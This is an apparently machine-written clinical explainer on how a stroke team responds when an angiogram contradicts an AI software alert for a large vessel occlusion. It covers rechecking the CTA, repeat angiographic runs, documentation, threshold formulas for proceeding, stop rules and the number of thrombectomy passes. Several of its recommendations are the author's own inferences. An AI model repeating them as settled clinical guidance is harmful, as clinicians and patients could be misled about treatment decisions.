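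| Look for bleeding or another cause | Combining the images with the history and examination (American College of Radiology) | A new brain scan before the team settles on an explanation |

The steps can overlap. A colleague can read the CTA while the operator takes more pictures and a nurse or neurologist examines the patient.

### Pause before a device crosses the site

Many operators remove clots with a stent retriever, a mesh tube that grips the clot. *Post-operative neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio and outcome after thrombectomy in acute ischemic stroke* describes a typical procedure. The team used the CTA, symptoms and angiogram together to locate the blockage. The operator then steered a fine wire and a microcatheter past the clot, opened the mesh and pulled it back.

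If the angiogram and the CTA disagree about whether there is a clot, the wire and microcatheter should stay short of the suspected site. Crossing an open artery could tear or pierce its wall, and there may be no clot to remove. The larger guide catheter can stay in the neck because the operator may need it for more images. Clots can form in an idle catheter, so the team has to keep flushing it, as Schirmer and colleagues recommend for any cerebral angiogram.

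AMC PSO also suggests a safety pause in complex procedures and in those lasting more than two hours. Most thrombectomies are shorter, so a rule based on time alone would rarely help here.

During the pause, the team should confirm aloud who the patient is, which side the alert named, when the scanner took the CTA and when the patient received any clot-dissolving drug. The side is easy to reverse because CT images conventionally show the patient's left on the viewer's right, and each half of the brain controls the opposite side of the body. A transferred patient may have two CTAs, only one of which triggered the alert. The team should use the time of the scan, since the alert may have reached a particular phone much later.

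Someone should repeat each answer back. AMC PSO describes a woman who died after a liver biopsy. Her nurse remembered telling the team during the time-out that the patient was taking the blood thinner Plavix, but nobody had repeated this back, and the team did not remember hearing it.

### Return to the original CTA

The operator is wearing sterile gloves, so a colleague will usually have to open the scan. They should use the full set of images on a workstation, because the marked image mainly shows where the software inferred a blockage. To check this, the reader has to follow the named artery upwards from the neck, slice by slice, and see whether the contrast stops completely, thins out at a narrowing or continues into the branches. They should also look for movement and poor contrast timing.

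Schirmer and colleagues recommend the catheter angiogram as the reference standard when a non-invasive scan is ambiguous, so it carries more weight in judging whether the artery is open now, but only the CTA can show whether it was open an hour ago.

Running the software again on the same scan adds almost no information. If the program always gives the same result for the same file, a second alert is certain to follow the first, whether or not the patient had an LVO. The second alert therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it doesn't change the probability of an LVO and doesn't confirm the first alert.

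Rerunning the software makes sense if it received faulty input, such as an incomplete scan or the wrong patient's images. A different company's program would add a little more information, but it would still analyze the same scan, with the same movement or badly timed contrast. In the Korean comparison by Ha and colleagues, both products flagged the same man with a moderately narrowed M1. A new CTA would provide new evidence, but angiography through the catheter already in place can show the artery more clearly.

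### Finish the angiogram

In a single view of the first injection, one artery can lie in front of another and hide a missing branch, so the operator needs a second view from a different angle. A biplane system, which has two X-ray cameras, records both views from one injection. Schirmer and colleagues recommend biplane systems because they reduce the amount of contrast the patient receives. The American College of Radiology calls for a field of view that fits the whole head from the front and from the side, and for high-dose settings to be available for cases that need extra sensitivity.

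The operator should keep recording after the main arteries have filled. If a branch is blocked, the brain tissue it supplies may fill late, or backwards through neighboring vessels. This delay can be easier to notice than the missing branch. The last images show the veins, where a clot can also cause a stroke.

The operator should also check the neck arteries. In *Thrombectomy for acute large vessel occlusion in posterior and anterior circulation* (Kuribara, Iihoshi and colleagues, 2021), 37 of 353 patients (10%) had tandem lesions, meaning a second blockage or severe narrowing upstream of the clot. An upstream blockage can hide the clot beyond it. In the case report *Early detection of large‐vessel occlusion stroke after cardiac surgery using CT angiography*, the first injection showed a blocked right internal carotid artery in the neck. Another injection showed a blocked M2 only after the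 team had sucked out the clots in the carotid.

The symptoms determine which other arteries to inject. Weakness on the right with loss of speech suggests the left carotid territory. Double vision, severe unsteadiness or a falling level of consciousness suggests the back of the brain. Each additional catheter placement adds contrast, radiation and a small risk of causing a stroke. Schirmer and colleagues advise fitting the examination to the clinical question, which supports injecting only the arteries that could explain the symptoms.

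### Repeat the run if time has passed

An artery can change while the operator is working. *Individualized intravenous thrombolytic strategy for acute ischemic stroke with large vessel occlusion* (Xing, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes a 67-year-old man in Shanghai with sudden left-sided weakness and an NIHSS score of 14. A plain CT showed a bright right M1, a sign of clot. The team started a clot-dissolving drug and took him to the angiography suite.

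The first angiogram confirmed that M1 was blocked. Six minutes later M1 was open and the remaining clot had moved into M2. After another five minutes the whole artery was open, and no device had touched it. The man's NIHSS score fell to 1 within a day, and at 90 days he had no symptoms.

This case did not involve AI, but it shows how much the timing of an image can matter. If the team had taken its first run 11 minutes later, the artery would have looked normal, and the earlier diagnosis might have looked like a mistake. If the operator had relied on the first run and inserted a device after the clot had cleared, the device would have passed through an open artery.

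A repeat run is most useful just before a device crosses the suspected site, especially if the patient has recently received a clot-dissolving drug or several minutes have passed since the last image. It can also show whether a remaining fragment has moved. This advice is inferred from the case, since no standard sets an interval for repeat runs.

The case does not justify waiting for a blocked artery to open. Xing and colleagues cite the EXTEND-IA trial, in which only 11% of patients assigned to thrombectomy had most of their clot dissolve before the angiogram. If the clot remains and the patient meets the treatment criteria, the operator should remove it.

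### Examine the patient again

The American College of Radiology requires periodic neurological checks throughout the procedure. The examiner should compare each result with the last examination before sedation, because a score from the first hospital may be out of date.

Sedation makes the comparison less reliable. A drowsy patient may speak poorly, ignore one side or barely lift an arm, any of which can look like a stroke. Under general anesthesia, the patient cannot speak or follow commands, so most of the NIHSS cannot be used. Kuribara and colleagues generally used sedation, with general anesthesia for patients who needed a breathing tube because of impaired consciousness. The sickest patients may therefore be the hardest to re-examine. The trials that Prabhakaran and colleagues review found similar results at 90 days with sedation and general anesthesia, so hospitals have no strong reason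 to choose one method for all patients.

If a sedated patient can suddenly move an arm that was limp, the improvement is probably real. If the arm still doesn't move, the drugs may be the reason. The anesthesia team may be able to lighten the sedation. Before they do, the operator should withdraw any fine device from the brain arteries, because it could injure a vessel if the patient wakes and moves.

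### Look for bleeding or another cause

A catheter angiogram shows the inside of the vessels, so it can miss blood that has already leaked into the brain. If the patient has worsened, or has not improved even though the artery is open, the team needs a new brain scan. Many angiography suites can produce a CT-like image by rotating the X-ray camera around the head. Elsewhere, the patient has to go back to the CT scanner.

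A clear scan in the suite does not rule out later bleeding. Xing's team scanned the 67-year-old man as soon as his artery had opened and saw no hemorrhage, but a CT at 24 hours showed one, though it caused no symptoms. The team had stopped the drug at three-fifths of the standard dose because the artery was open. Another patient in the same report also bled after an early stop. These cases give no sign that stopping early prevents bleeding, but two patients are too few to settle the question. Alteplase can be stopped early because it is infused over time, whereas tenecteplase, the other drug that Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend, is given as a single injection.

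If the scan shows no bleeding, the team should consider other explanations, such as a seizure, low blood sugar, migraine or a clot in the veins. The angiogram may also show a tear in an artery wall or a spasm that the CTA reader mistook for a blockage.

### From finding to action

The table applies to patients whose alert reported an LVO. It does not cover the rules for who may stop a procedure or at what threshold.

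| Finding | Usual action | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open artery, patient better | End the procedure. Monitor the patient, repeat the brain scan and look for the source of a clot | Inferred |
| Open artery, deficit persists | Do not attempt thrombectomy there. Check other arteries that fit the symptoms, then scan for bleeding and brain damage | Inferred |
| Narrowing, with blood flowing past it | Usually avoid a balloon or stent. Consider drugs to prevent another clot | Inferred from evidence in Prabhakaran and colleagues |
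| Clot in a small branch | Usually leave it if the deficit is mild. Decide case by case if the deficit is severe | DISTAL and ESCAPE-MeVO trials, as Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret them |
| Blockage elsewhere | Treat it if it explains the symptoms and meets the usual criteria | Criteria from Prabhakaran and colleagues; matching to symptoms inferred |

Patients whose team stops after finding the artery open often do well. In Lewis and colleagues' Pennsylvania transfer study, 81% of the patients who did not have a thrombectomy went home or to inpatient rehabilitation, compared with 66% of those who did. The first group had milder strokes on arrival, so the difference doesn't show that stopping improved their recovery.

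A persisting deficit does not prove the operator missed a clot. Xing and colleagues' second patient was an 80-year-old man with a blocked branch of the left M1. A perfusion scan, which maps blood flow through the brain, suggested that some tissue was already dead. The artery opened fully without a device 15 minutes after the first angiogram, but his NIHSS score stayed at 14. He bled into the damaged area and had a moderately severe disability at 90 days. Once the artery had opened, clot removal could not have helped him because no clot was left.

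Drug treatment depends on what the patient has already received. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend aspirin within 48 hours of an ischemic stroke, but warn against giving it intravenously within 90 minutes of starting a clot-dissolving drug. They consider the risk of any antiplatelet drug uncertain for the first 24 hours after clot-dissolving treatment. The operator therefore needs to tell the stroke team exactly when the patient received the clot-dissolving drug.

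A narrowed artery may have caused a false alarm, or a clot may have formed there and dissolved. In Kuribara and colleagues' series, 8% of patients with a blockage at the front of the brain had an underlying narrowing in a brain artery, as did 23% of those with a blockage at the back. An operator who sees a narrowing may be tempted to widen it.

The best evidence against routine use of a balloon or stent comes from ANGEL-REBOOT, a Chinese trial of 348 patients whose arteries remained largely blocked after thrombectomy. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that these treatments did not improve outcomes at 90 days and led to more complications. They also cite an observational study, RESCUE ICAS, in which 42% of patients who received a stent were independent at 90 days, versus 28% of those who did not. Patients in these studies had poor flow after a failed thrombectomy. If blood is already flowing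 well past the narrowing, the patient has less to gain from treatment, but the risk of bleeding or tearing the artery remains.

According to the guideline, 21 days of aspirin and clopidogrel is reasonable for some patients who have had a minor stroke from a narrowed artery and have not received a clot-dissolving drug. That decision can wait until the patient has left the suite.

If the operator finds a large blockage in an artery the alert did not name, the usual treatment criteria apply. Prabhakaran and colleagues strongly recommend thrombectomy within six hours for a blocked internal carotid or M1 if the patient has an NIHSS score of at least 6, had little or no disability before the stroke and does not have the most extensive early brain damage on CT. Selected patients qualify for up to 24 hours. For a blocked basilar artery, at the back of the brain, they strongly recommend thrombectomy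 within 24 hours if the patient has an NIHSS score of at least 10 and limited early damage.

The blockage also has to explain the symptoms. In the case after cardiac surgery, the angiogram showed that both internal carotid arteries were blocked. The team did not treat the left one because it was not causing the patient's deficits, and treating it would have added risk without addressing the stroke.

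When a patient has a blockage in the neck as well as a clot in the brain, removing the clot is still worthwhile, but physicians disagree about how to treat the neck blockage. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 46 observational studies that linked immediate carotid stenting to better recovery but also to more brain bleeding. A survey of 220 physicians found many areas of uncertainty.

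### Clots in smaller arteries

A clot that has moved out of M1 presents a harder choice, because the operator can see it and may be able to reach it. Two trials published in 2025 tested thrombectomy for such blockages. Both compared it with medical treatment alone, which could include a clot-dissolving drug. Prabhakaran and colleagues summarize their results:

| | DISTAL | ESCAPE-MeVO |
|---|---|---|
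| Time since the patient was last known well | Up to 24 hours | Up to 12 hours |
| NIHSS score required | At least 4, or lower if disabling | Above 5, or 3 to 5 if disabling |
| Received a clot-dissolving drug | 65% | 58% |
| Little or no disability at 90 days, thrombectomy | 35% | 42% |
| Little or no disability at 90 days, medical treatment | 38% | 43% |

Both trials included blockages in M2 and M3 and in similar branches of the arteries that supply the front and back of the brain, and neither found a benefit from thrombectomy. In ESCAPE-MeVO, the rate of death was 82% higher with thrombectomy (confidence interval 6% to 212%), and more patients bled. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that operators should not routinely use stent retrievers in patients who would have qualified for these trials.

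A patient whose angiogram contradicts an alert may differ from the patients in the trials. Median NIHSS scores in the trials were only 6 and 7, while the Pennsylvania patients who did not have a thrombectomy had a median of 12 on arrival at the stroke center. Many of these Pennsylvania patients had a clot in a distant branch. Prabhakaran and colleagues say that the benefit remains uncertain for patients with more severe deficits and for those who have not received a clot-dissolving drug. The trials also relied heavily on stent retrievers, so suction through a catheter might give different results.

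Clots in M2 are particularly hard to judge because its branches vary in size and physicians do not name them consistently. Earlier evidence supported treating large M2 branches close to M1, but the 2025 trials grouped M2 with smaller vessels. For a clot just beyond M1, the size of the branch, the severity of the symptoms and the amount of brain still at risk matter more than whether the branch is labeled M2. The trials give much stronger support for not intervening when a patient has mild symptoms and a clot in M3.

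### When the software gave no alert

Sometimes the software gives no alert but the angiogram shows a blockage. The team may have brought the patient to the suite because a physician saw the blockage on the CTA, or because the symptoms strongly suggested one. Delay is more harmful here than when the artery is open, because brain tissue may be dying while the team investigates. If the blockage fits the symptoms and the patient meets the criteria, the operator should treat it and look into the missing alert later.

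Before opening the blockage, the operator should still check whether it is old, since opening an old blockage would not relieve the new symptoms. The operator should also compare it with the CTA and any earlier runs, because the procedure itself can dislodge a clot or cause one to form. Schirmer and colleagues recommend prompt treatment of complications during an angiogram, including emergency thrombectomy for a large clot.

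The clot may also have arrived after the scan. In *Subsequent Acute Ischemic Stroke in a Patient with Monocular Vision Loss*, a CTA before treatment with a clot-dissolving drug showed that the large brain arteries were open. A later CTA showed a blocked M1, and thrombectomy restored full flow. Software that sent no alert for the first scan would have been right about M1. A patient whose symptoms worsen after a negative result therefore needs new images.

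### What to record and what to tell the family

Before leaving the room, the operator should debrief the team and write the procedure note. Schirmer and colleagues suggest a standard report covering the history, indication, technique, findings and impression. The American College of Radiology also calls for permanent storage of the angiogram and an estimate of the radiation dose, and encourages hospitals to save the images that guided decisions during the procedure. These standards do not say how to record a contradicted alert, but the note could usefully add:

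- the software's name and version, what it reported and when
- when the scanner took the CTA, and who has read the full images
- when the patient received any clot-dissolving drug, and how much
- which arteries the operator injected, from which angles and at what times
- the examination before and after the angiogram, and the level of sedation
- whether a device crossed the suspected site, and why the operator went on or stopped

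The operator should keep observations separate from explanations in the note, because later readers tend to repeat whatever the first note says. An entry might read: "Alert for left M1, CTA taken 13:17. Left M1 open in two views at 14:31 and 14:38. No device crossed the site. Full CTA reading pending." It would be premature to write "AI false positive" or "clot dissolved."

A missing note can put the patient at risk. AMC PSO describes a procedure that a physician performed but never documented. The next day, another physician found the paper order, saw no record of the procedure and called the patient back for it. The patient's nurse knew it had already taken place and intervened.

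The stroke unit also needs to hear the result in person. AMC PSO recommends a spoken handoff in which the receiving clinician confirms the information. The unit should know that the patient has had an arterial puncture but no thrombectomy, whether the cause of the symptoms is still uncertain, and who will follow up. Staff have to keep checking the puncture site and the patient's neurological state.

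The American College of Radiology expects the physician who performed the angiogram to discuss the results and any complications with the patient, or with the family if the patient can't communicate or understand. Schirmer and colleagues add that this conversation should happen where people can absorb and remember what they hear, which is rarely possible in a corridor outside the suite. The operator can explain that a scan suggested a blocked artery but the angiogram showed it open, so the team did not try to remove a clot. If nobody has reread the CTA yet, the operator should say that the clot may have dissolved or the alert may have been wrong, and tell the family when to expect an answer. A sedated patient will need to hear the explanation again once awake.

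## When should a procedure be aborted, and how is a stop rule written?

An operator who has found an open artery and finished the checks still has to decide whether to stop, usually with a team that came to remove a clot. A stop rule settles part of that decision before the case begins by naming a condition under which the team will pause or abort. AMC PSO advises teams to stop and re-evaluate at critical points but leaves each hospital to choose those points. The advice is expert consensus, with no data on whether such stops help patients, so a hospital that wants a rule for AI alerts has to base it on more general evidence.

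### The parts of a stop rule

A stop rule needs a trigger that two people looking at the same screen would agree on, such as "the artery named in the alert fills normally in two views" rather than "the angiogram doesn't fit." The rule also needs a set point at which it applies, such as before a wire crosses the suspected site. Otherwise, each person in the room can assume that the moment to speak up comes later.

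The default action is what the team does if nobody makes a decision, which often happens when people are hurried. At each step of the procedure, the default should therefore guard against the more harmful mistake, whether that is continuing wrongly or stopping wrongly.

The rule must also name who may call a stop. AMC PSO wants a designated team member to lead any mid-procedure pause, and wants hospitals to write escalation protocols that let staff go up the chain of command. The person who calls the stop needs enough spare attention to notice a trigger, which is hard for a nurse who is handing over catheters. AMC PSO quotes a nurse educator who described a case in which nobody realized that a sedative required monitoring, and the nurse was busy assisting with the procedure.

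Finally, the rule specifies who may override the stop and what they must record. This will usually be the operator, because they are responsible for the procedure. Having to state the reason and the time aloud makes an override deliberate, and lets the hospital later count overrides and check how often they were right.

A hard stop blocks the next step until someone meets a condition, such as getting a second physician's agreement, whereas a prompt is a question the operator can dismiss. Nothing in an angiography suite physically stops the operator, so other people have to enforce a hard stop there. For example, the nurse might leave the stent retriever in its sterile packaging until the operator has met the condition.

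In a randomized trial of electronic prescribing that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010, clinicians who encountered a near-hard stop dropped a risky combination of warfarin and an antibiotic in 57% of cases, compared with 14% under usual practice. The investigators ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A hard stop in stroke care could cause similar harm much faster, so it needs a narrow trigger and a quick override.

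### How sure does the operator have to be?

A stop rule can't require certainty, because brain tissue would die during the wait. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out how much certainty is enough by comparing the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease with the harm of treating one who doesn't.

Let *p* be the chance that the patient has a treatable blockage. *B* is how much better off a patient with a blockage will be if the team goes ahead. *H* is how much worse off a patient without one will be. Going ahead is worthwhile on average if

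*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms with *p* gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *H*. The team should therefore proceed if *p* is above the threshold

*p*\* = *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*H*), which makes it easier to see that the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit (*B*) to harm (*H*). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%.

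For thrombectomy, *B* is about 0.38, which is one divided by 2.6. Lewis and colleagues cite the pooled results of five trials as showing that for every 2.6 patients treated, one ends up at least one level less disabled on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

If an angiogram leaves 1 in 200 patients without a blockage one level worse off, *H* is 0.005 and the threshold is 0.005 ÷ 0.385, or about 1.3%. If passing a device through the artery does this to 1 in 20, *H* is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 0.43, or about 12%. An angiogram can therefore be worth doing even when a treatable blockage is quite unlikely, but passing a device requires a probability about nine times as high.

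### Replacing the assumed harms with measured ones

Diagnostic angiograms are fairly safe. Tafelmeier, Kesseler and colleagues (2023), in *Spectrum of Complications and Complication Rates After Diagnostic Catheter Angiography in Neuroradiology*, reviewed 2,340 of them at a German university hospital. Neurological complications occurred in 0.68% of the angiograms, and in 0.13% the symptoms lasted more than a week. The rate of all complications that staff noticed, including headaches and bruising at the groin, was 3.2% overall and 4.3% in emergencies. The paper reports a significantly higher risk in emergencies, but the difference between 13 complications in 305 emergency angiograms and 62 in the other 2,035 (3.0%) looks too small to support that.

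More recent evidence shows a similar neurological risk. In *Transradial vs Transfemoral Access for Cerebral Angiography*, Ni, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomized 861 patients in China to a puncture at the wrist or the groin. Neurological complications occurred in 0.5% of the wrist group and 0.7% of the groin group, and nobody died. These patients had been living independently and were not having emergency stroke treatment, so a sick patient treated in the middle of the night probably faces more risk.

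Devices are more dangerous. *PREVENT* (Schulze-Zachau, Rommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the operator perforates a brain artery in 1% to 6% of thrombectomies, and that about half of those patients die. *Insights into vessel perforations during thrombectomy* followed 459 such patients. By 90 days, 52% had died and only 16% were independent, though some of those who died would have died of their strokes anyway. *Sequential decision-making in endovascular stroke therapy* (Meucci, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader measure, adverse events, which occurred in 8% of patients in a German registry who had a single attempt at removing the clot.

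The table puts these rates into the formula, with *B* at 0.38 throughout.

| Step | What counts as harm | *H* | Threshold *p*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angiogram | Neurological symptoms lasting over a week (Tafelmeier and colleagues) | 0.13% | 0.3% |
| Angiogram | Assumed in the example | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Angiogram | Any neurological complication (Tafelmeier and colleagues) | 0.68% | 1.8% |
| Angiogram | Any noticed complication, emergencies (Tafelmeier and colleagues) | 4.3% | 10% |
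| Device | Perforation, lowest estimate (Schulze-Zachau and colleagues) | 1% | 2.6% |
| Device | Assumed in the example | 5% | 12% |
| Device | Perforation, highest estimate (Schulze-Zachau and colleagues) | 6% | 14% |
| Device | Any adverse event, one attempt (Meucci and colleagues) | 8% | 17% |

The assumed harms are reasonable overall, though the 10% figure for an angiogram is too high because it gives a bruise the same weight as a lasting disability. The device figures are less certain because they come from patients who had clots, and nobody has measured how often a device injures an artery that was open all along. The adverse events also include clots that moved during the procedure, which can't happen if there is no clot.

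A perforation can also be far worse than one level of disability. To account for this, Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm by a number that reflects how heavily the patient weighs it. If a device harms 5% of patients and the patient weighs that harm three times as heavily as the benefit, *H* becomes 0.15 and the threshold rises to 28%.

They also warn against counting an outcome twice. The formula works only if *p* is the chance of the disease and *B* and *H* describe what follows from it. An operator who raises *p* because the patient is likely to end up disabled counts the disability twice, because *B* and *H* already account for it. For an alert, *p* should mean the chance that the artery is blocked now.

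*B* shrinks if the clot has moved into a smaller branch. The DISTAL and ESCAPE-MeVO trials found no benefit from treating such clots, but the newer ORIENTAL-MeVO trial did. *Evidence, strategies, and pathways for thrombectomy in medium vessel occlusion stroke* (Yang, Zhao and Sun, 2026) reports that 59% of patients in ORIENTAL-MeVO were independent at 90 days with thrombectomy and 47% without it. That trial required an NIHSS score of at least 6, so it left out the mildest strokes. A fourth trial, DISCOUNT, stopped early because patients did worse with thrombectomy.

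If *B* is 0.12, as in the favorable trial, the device threshold rises from 12% to 29%. Schulze-Zachau and colleagues report that perforation is about twice as common in these smaller vessels, and doubling *H* to 0.10 raises the threshold to 45%. If *B* is zero, as the two neutral trials suggest for the patients they enrolled, the threshold is 100% and the operator should not try to remove the clot even when it is clearly visible.

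### Why someone still has to read the CTA

A 1% threshold could seem to justify an angiogram after every alert. Schlossman and colleagues found that only 45% of Rapid's alerts were correct at the Irvine hospital, but even that rate is far above 1%.

But the formula applies when no further information is available, and here the hospital already has the CTA. Pauker and Kassirer's full method has two thresholds. Below the lower one, the physician neither tests nor treats, and above the upper one, the physician treats without testing. Between them, the physician tests first. The safer and quicker the test, the wider this middle range. Reading an existing scan poses no physical risk, and someone can do it while staff prepare the patient, so the middle range covers nearly every alert.

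The reader has to be careful, though, because on the figures above, cancelling the procedure for one patient with a treatable clot does as much harm as 76 needless angiograms (0.38 ÷ 0.005). Suppose that 450 of 1,000 alerts are correct, and that a reader recognizes 98% of the blocked arteries and 95% of the open ones. The reader will call about 532 scans open, and 9 of those patients (1.7%) will have a clot, which is still slightly above the threshold for an angiogram.

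A hurried "looks open to me" should therefore not be grounds for canceling the procedure when a patient has severe and typical symptoms. A clear reading of a good scan can justify canceling if the symptoms also fit an LVO poorly. Complication rates also understate the harm of going ahead, because they leave out unneeded anesthesia, a suite that the next patient can't use and the delay in finding the real diagnosis. If counting these harms raises *H* to 0.02, the threshold is 5%, and the same reading would be enough to stop.

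Even when the CTA reading doesn't change the decision to do an angiogram, it helps the operator decide what to do next. An operator who knows that the CTA showed a narrowed artery will be less inclined to push a device through it.

### Four places to apply the rule

**Before the puncture**, the stop rule should apply if nobody has read the full CTA, a reader has found the artery open, or the patient has improved markedly. Improvement is common among transferred patients. Lewis and colleagues cite one study in which 15% had recovered enough on arrival not to need thrombectomy. In another, 41% arrived with open arteries or only a distant clot, even though their average NIHSS score was 9.

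If the only problem is that nobody has read the scan, the team should delay the puncture for a few minutes while someone looks at it. If nobody can read it in that time and the symptoms fit, the team should go ahead by default, because the threshold for doing an angiogram is so low. A rule requiring the patient to wait indefinitely for a radiologist would guard against an unnecessary angiogram, which is a smaller harm than delayed treatment.

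Between puncturing the artery and taking the first angiogram, the operator should stop only if something has changed, for instance if a colleague reports that the CTA belongs to another patient. The patient has already run the risk of bleeding at the groin, which was the most common complication in the German series. Only the remaining risk counts, so the case for taking the angiogram is stronger than it was before the puncture.

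The patient's anatomy can also end the procedure. In Tafelmeier and colleagues' study, operators left 12 of 2,340 examinations unfinished. In 11, they couldn't get the catheter past the arteries of the pelvis or the shoulder. In the twelfth, the patient had poor kidney function and had already received too much contrast.

**Before a device crosses the site.** The threshold is now about 12%, and the angiogram has changed *p*. Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients who reach the suite still have a clot in the artery the alert named, and that a single view makes a blocked artery look open one time in ten. That view will look clear in 8 patients with a clot and in all 20 without one, so a patient with a clear view has a 29% chance of a clot. If a complete set of views misses one clot in 50, the chance falls to about 7%.

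The miss rates are assumptions, but they show why one clear view isn't enough to end the search and a full set usually is. At 29%, the formula alone would favor using a device, but the operator has no visible target and another view takes about a minute, so it is sensible to take that view first. At 7%, the operator should withdraw by default.

**After each failed pass.** If the angiogram has shown a clot and the first pass has failed to remove it, the blockage is certain. The physician then has to decide whether another pass will do more good than stopping.

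### How many passes to attempt

Meucci and colleagues treat the decision to abort as an optimal stopping problem, a mathematical problem about when to give up a series of attempts. Using records of 9,495 patients from the German registry, they compared, after each pass, patients whose operator stopped while the artery was still largely blocked to all those who had another pass. The second group's results include everything that happened later, whether or not the artery ever opened.

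| Passes so far | Independent at 90 days if the operator stopped without success | Independent at 90 days if the operator made another pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 30% |
| 2 | 18% | 25% |
| 3 | 11% | 20% |
| 4 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 6% | 15% |
| 6 | 6% | 13% |
| 7 or more | 5.5% | 7.9% |

Continuing was better than stopping through the sixth pass. From the seventh pass on, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The abstract reports this difference as negative, but the published percentages show a slightly positive one.

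An operator who has already made three passes has to compare 20% with 11% in the table. Patients who continued after three passes did slightly worse than patients who stopped after one, but that isn't a reason to stop after three, because the operator can no longer choose to stop after one.

These results probably make continuing look more beneficial than it is. The registry did not record why operators stopped, and some may have stopped because they had torn an artery or because the patient was already beyond help. Meucci and colleagues did not adjust for age or stroke severity. Their groups also add up to the whole cohort, so those who continued include patients who already had good flow and whose operator made another pass to improve it.

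Other studies found more harm among patients who had more passes. In the same registry, 8% of patients with one pass had adverse events, compared with 25% of those with seven or more. *Mechanical Thrombectomies Requiring an Increased Number of Passes*, a much smaller study, found complications in 12% of patients after one pass and 33% after six or more. The rate did not rise steadily in between, but patients with at least three passes had about twice the odds of a complication.

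*More Retrieval Attempts are Associated with Poorer Functional Outcome After Unsuccessful Thrombectomy* looked only at patients whose artery never reopened, to try to isolate the effect of the passes themselves. After the researchers matched patients for other differences, 14% of those with one or two attempts were independent at 90 days, compared with 4% of those with more. This suggests that failed passes harm the patient, but the study drew on the German registry, as Meucci and colleagues did, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings.

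Manufacturers set their own limits. Medtronic warns against more than three recovery attempts in the same vessel with its Solitaire X, and Stryker warned against more than six in its 2019 directions for the Trevo device. Both cite the safety of the vessel. An operator who follows the registry evidence to a sixth pass with the Solitaire would be well past Medtronic's limit, and would need to change devices or record a reason for continuing.

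The case for stopping early is stronger in smaller arteries. *Impact of the Recanalization Level and the First-Pass Effect on Functional Outcomes* suggests considering stopping in M2 if three passes have brought only marginal improvement, or if the branch is too winding or fragile. The DISCOUNT protocol allowed at most three passes.

In *Continuing early mTICI 2b recanalization may improve functional outcome*, Steffen, Van Horn and colleagues (2022) studied patients whose artery had partly reopened within two attempts. Continuing the procedure may have improved their recovery, but it was associated with more bleeding in the brain.

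The operator should pause immediately if a perforation occurs, whatever the count. It is unknown whether the operator should resume or abort once the bleeding stops. Schulze-Zachau and colleagues are setting up a registry of 500 perforations and 500 matched patients partly to answer this question.

### Why teams carry on regardless

By the time an angiogram comes back clear, an ambulance or helicopter may have brought the patient from another town, staff may have come in during the night, and the team has punctured an artery. None of this can be undone, so it is not a reason to use a device. People still tend to feel that stopping would waste the effort, which psychologists call the sunk cost effect. The threshold formula leaves out past effort because *B* and *H* describe only what happens next.

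Commitment to the plan adds to the pressure to continue. The alert gives everyone the same plan before they see the patient, and each completed step makes that plan feel more certain without adding evidence about the artery. Staff may then read an ambiguous shadow as the expected clot, and automation bias can make this more likely.

Rank makes it harder for anyone to object. The operator is often the most senior person in the room and the only one with a full view of what the catheter is doing. A technologist who thinks the artery looks open has to contradict an expert in the procedure. AMC PSO notes that staff in procedural areas are less likely than those in operating rooms to have had significant team safety training, and that many physicians in these areas have limited experience using the whole team in a crisis.

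If the team agrees on a stop rule before the procedure, when no one is under pressure, the technologist can report that the trigger has been met and doesn't have to challenge the physician's judgment.

### Lessons from time-outs and go-arounds

The time-out before an operation is the most familiar stop rule in medicine, and evidence for it is mixed. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that after hospitals in eight cities around the world introduced a surgical checklist that included a time-out, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues reported no significant fall in deaths or complications at 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted such checklists.

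The two studies differ in many ways. Hospitals in the first chose to take part and had help introducing the checklist, whereas most of those in Ontario were responding to a government reporting requirement. A plausible reading is that a pause helps if people use it to exchange information and does little if they only recite the checklist. In the fatal biopsy that AMC PSO describes, the team had held the required time-out but did not remember hearing about the patient's blood thinner.

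Aviation has a rule closer to an abort. If a plane is too fast, too high or badly lined up at a set height before landing, airline policy usually requires the crew to go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organization, concluded in 2017 that crews go around after only about 3% of unstable approaches. These crews are trained and have a written rule with numerical limits, but most of the landings they continue end safely, so they learn from experience to see the rule as overcautious. Needless passes through an open artery will also usually end without injury, so operators could come to see a stop rule the same way.

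The comparison with aviation has limits. A go-around uses fuel and takes some minutes, but the plane can then try to land again. A patient with a blocked artery loses brain tissue during a pause, so an unneeded stop does much more harm than an unneeded go-around. Instruments also measure a plane's speed and height directly, whereas the operator has to judge whether an artery is open. Aviation's low compliance is a good reason to record every trigger and every override, but it can't be used to estimate how often a hospital's own teams would comply.

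### Fixed rules or the operator's discretion?

Fixed rules work best when the trigger is easy to see and the right response rarely varies. The clear angiogram meets both conditions, because everyone in the room can see it and there is rarely a reason to use a device in an artery that is open in two views. Fixed rules also protect junior staff and make an operator's decisions comparable with those of colleagues.

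A fixed limit is poorly suited to the number of passes. A fourth pass could be right for a patient with a large clot and severe symptoms but wrong for one with a small clot in M2. Meucci and colleagues argue against rigid limits for this reason, and the two manufacturers' warnings differ, so they give little support to any single number. A fixed limit could also make an operator stop just before a pass that would have succeeded, since nearly a third of fifth and sixth passes in the registry succeeded.

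It makes sense for a stop rule to set the pause in advance and let the operator decide what to do next. The exception is crossing a site where no one can see a blockage, which deserves a hard stop because the check takes minutes and the injury could be fatal. After a failed pass, a spoken prompt is enough. At the third failed pass, the operator might say how much flow has returned, what will be different about the next attempt and whether it is permitted under the device's warning.

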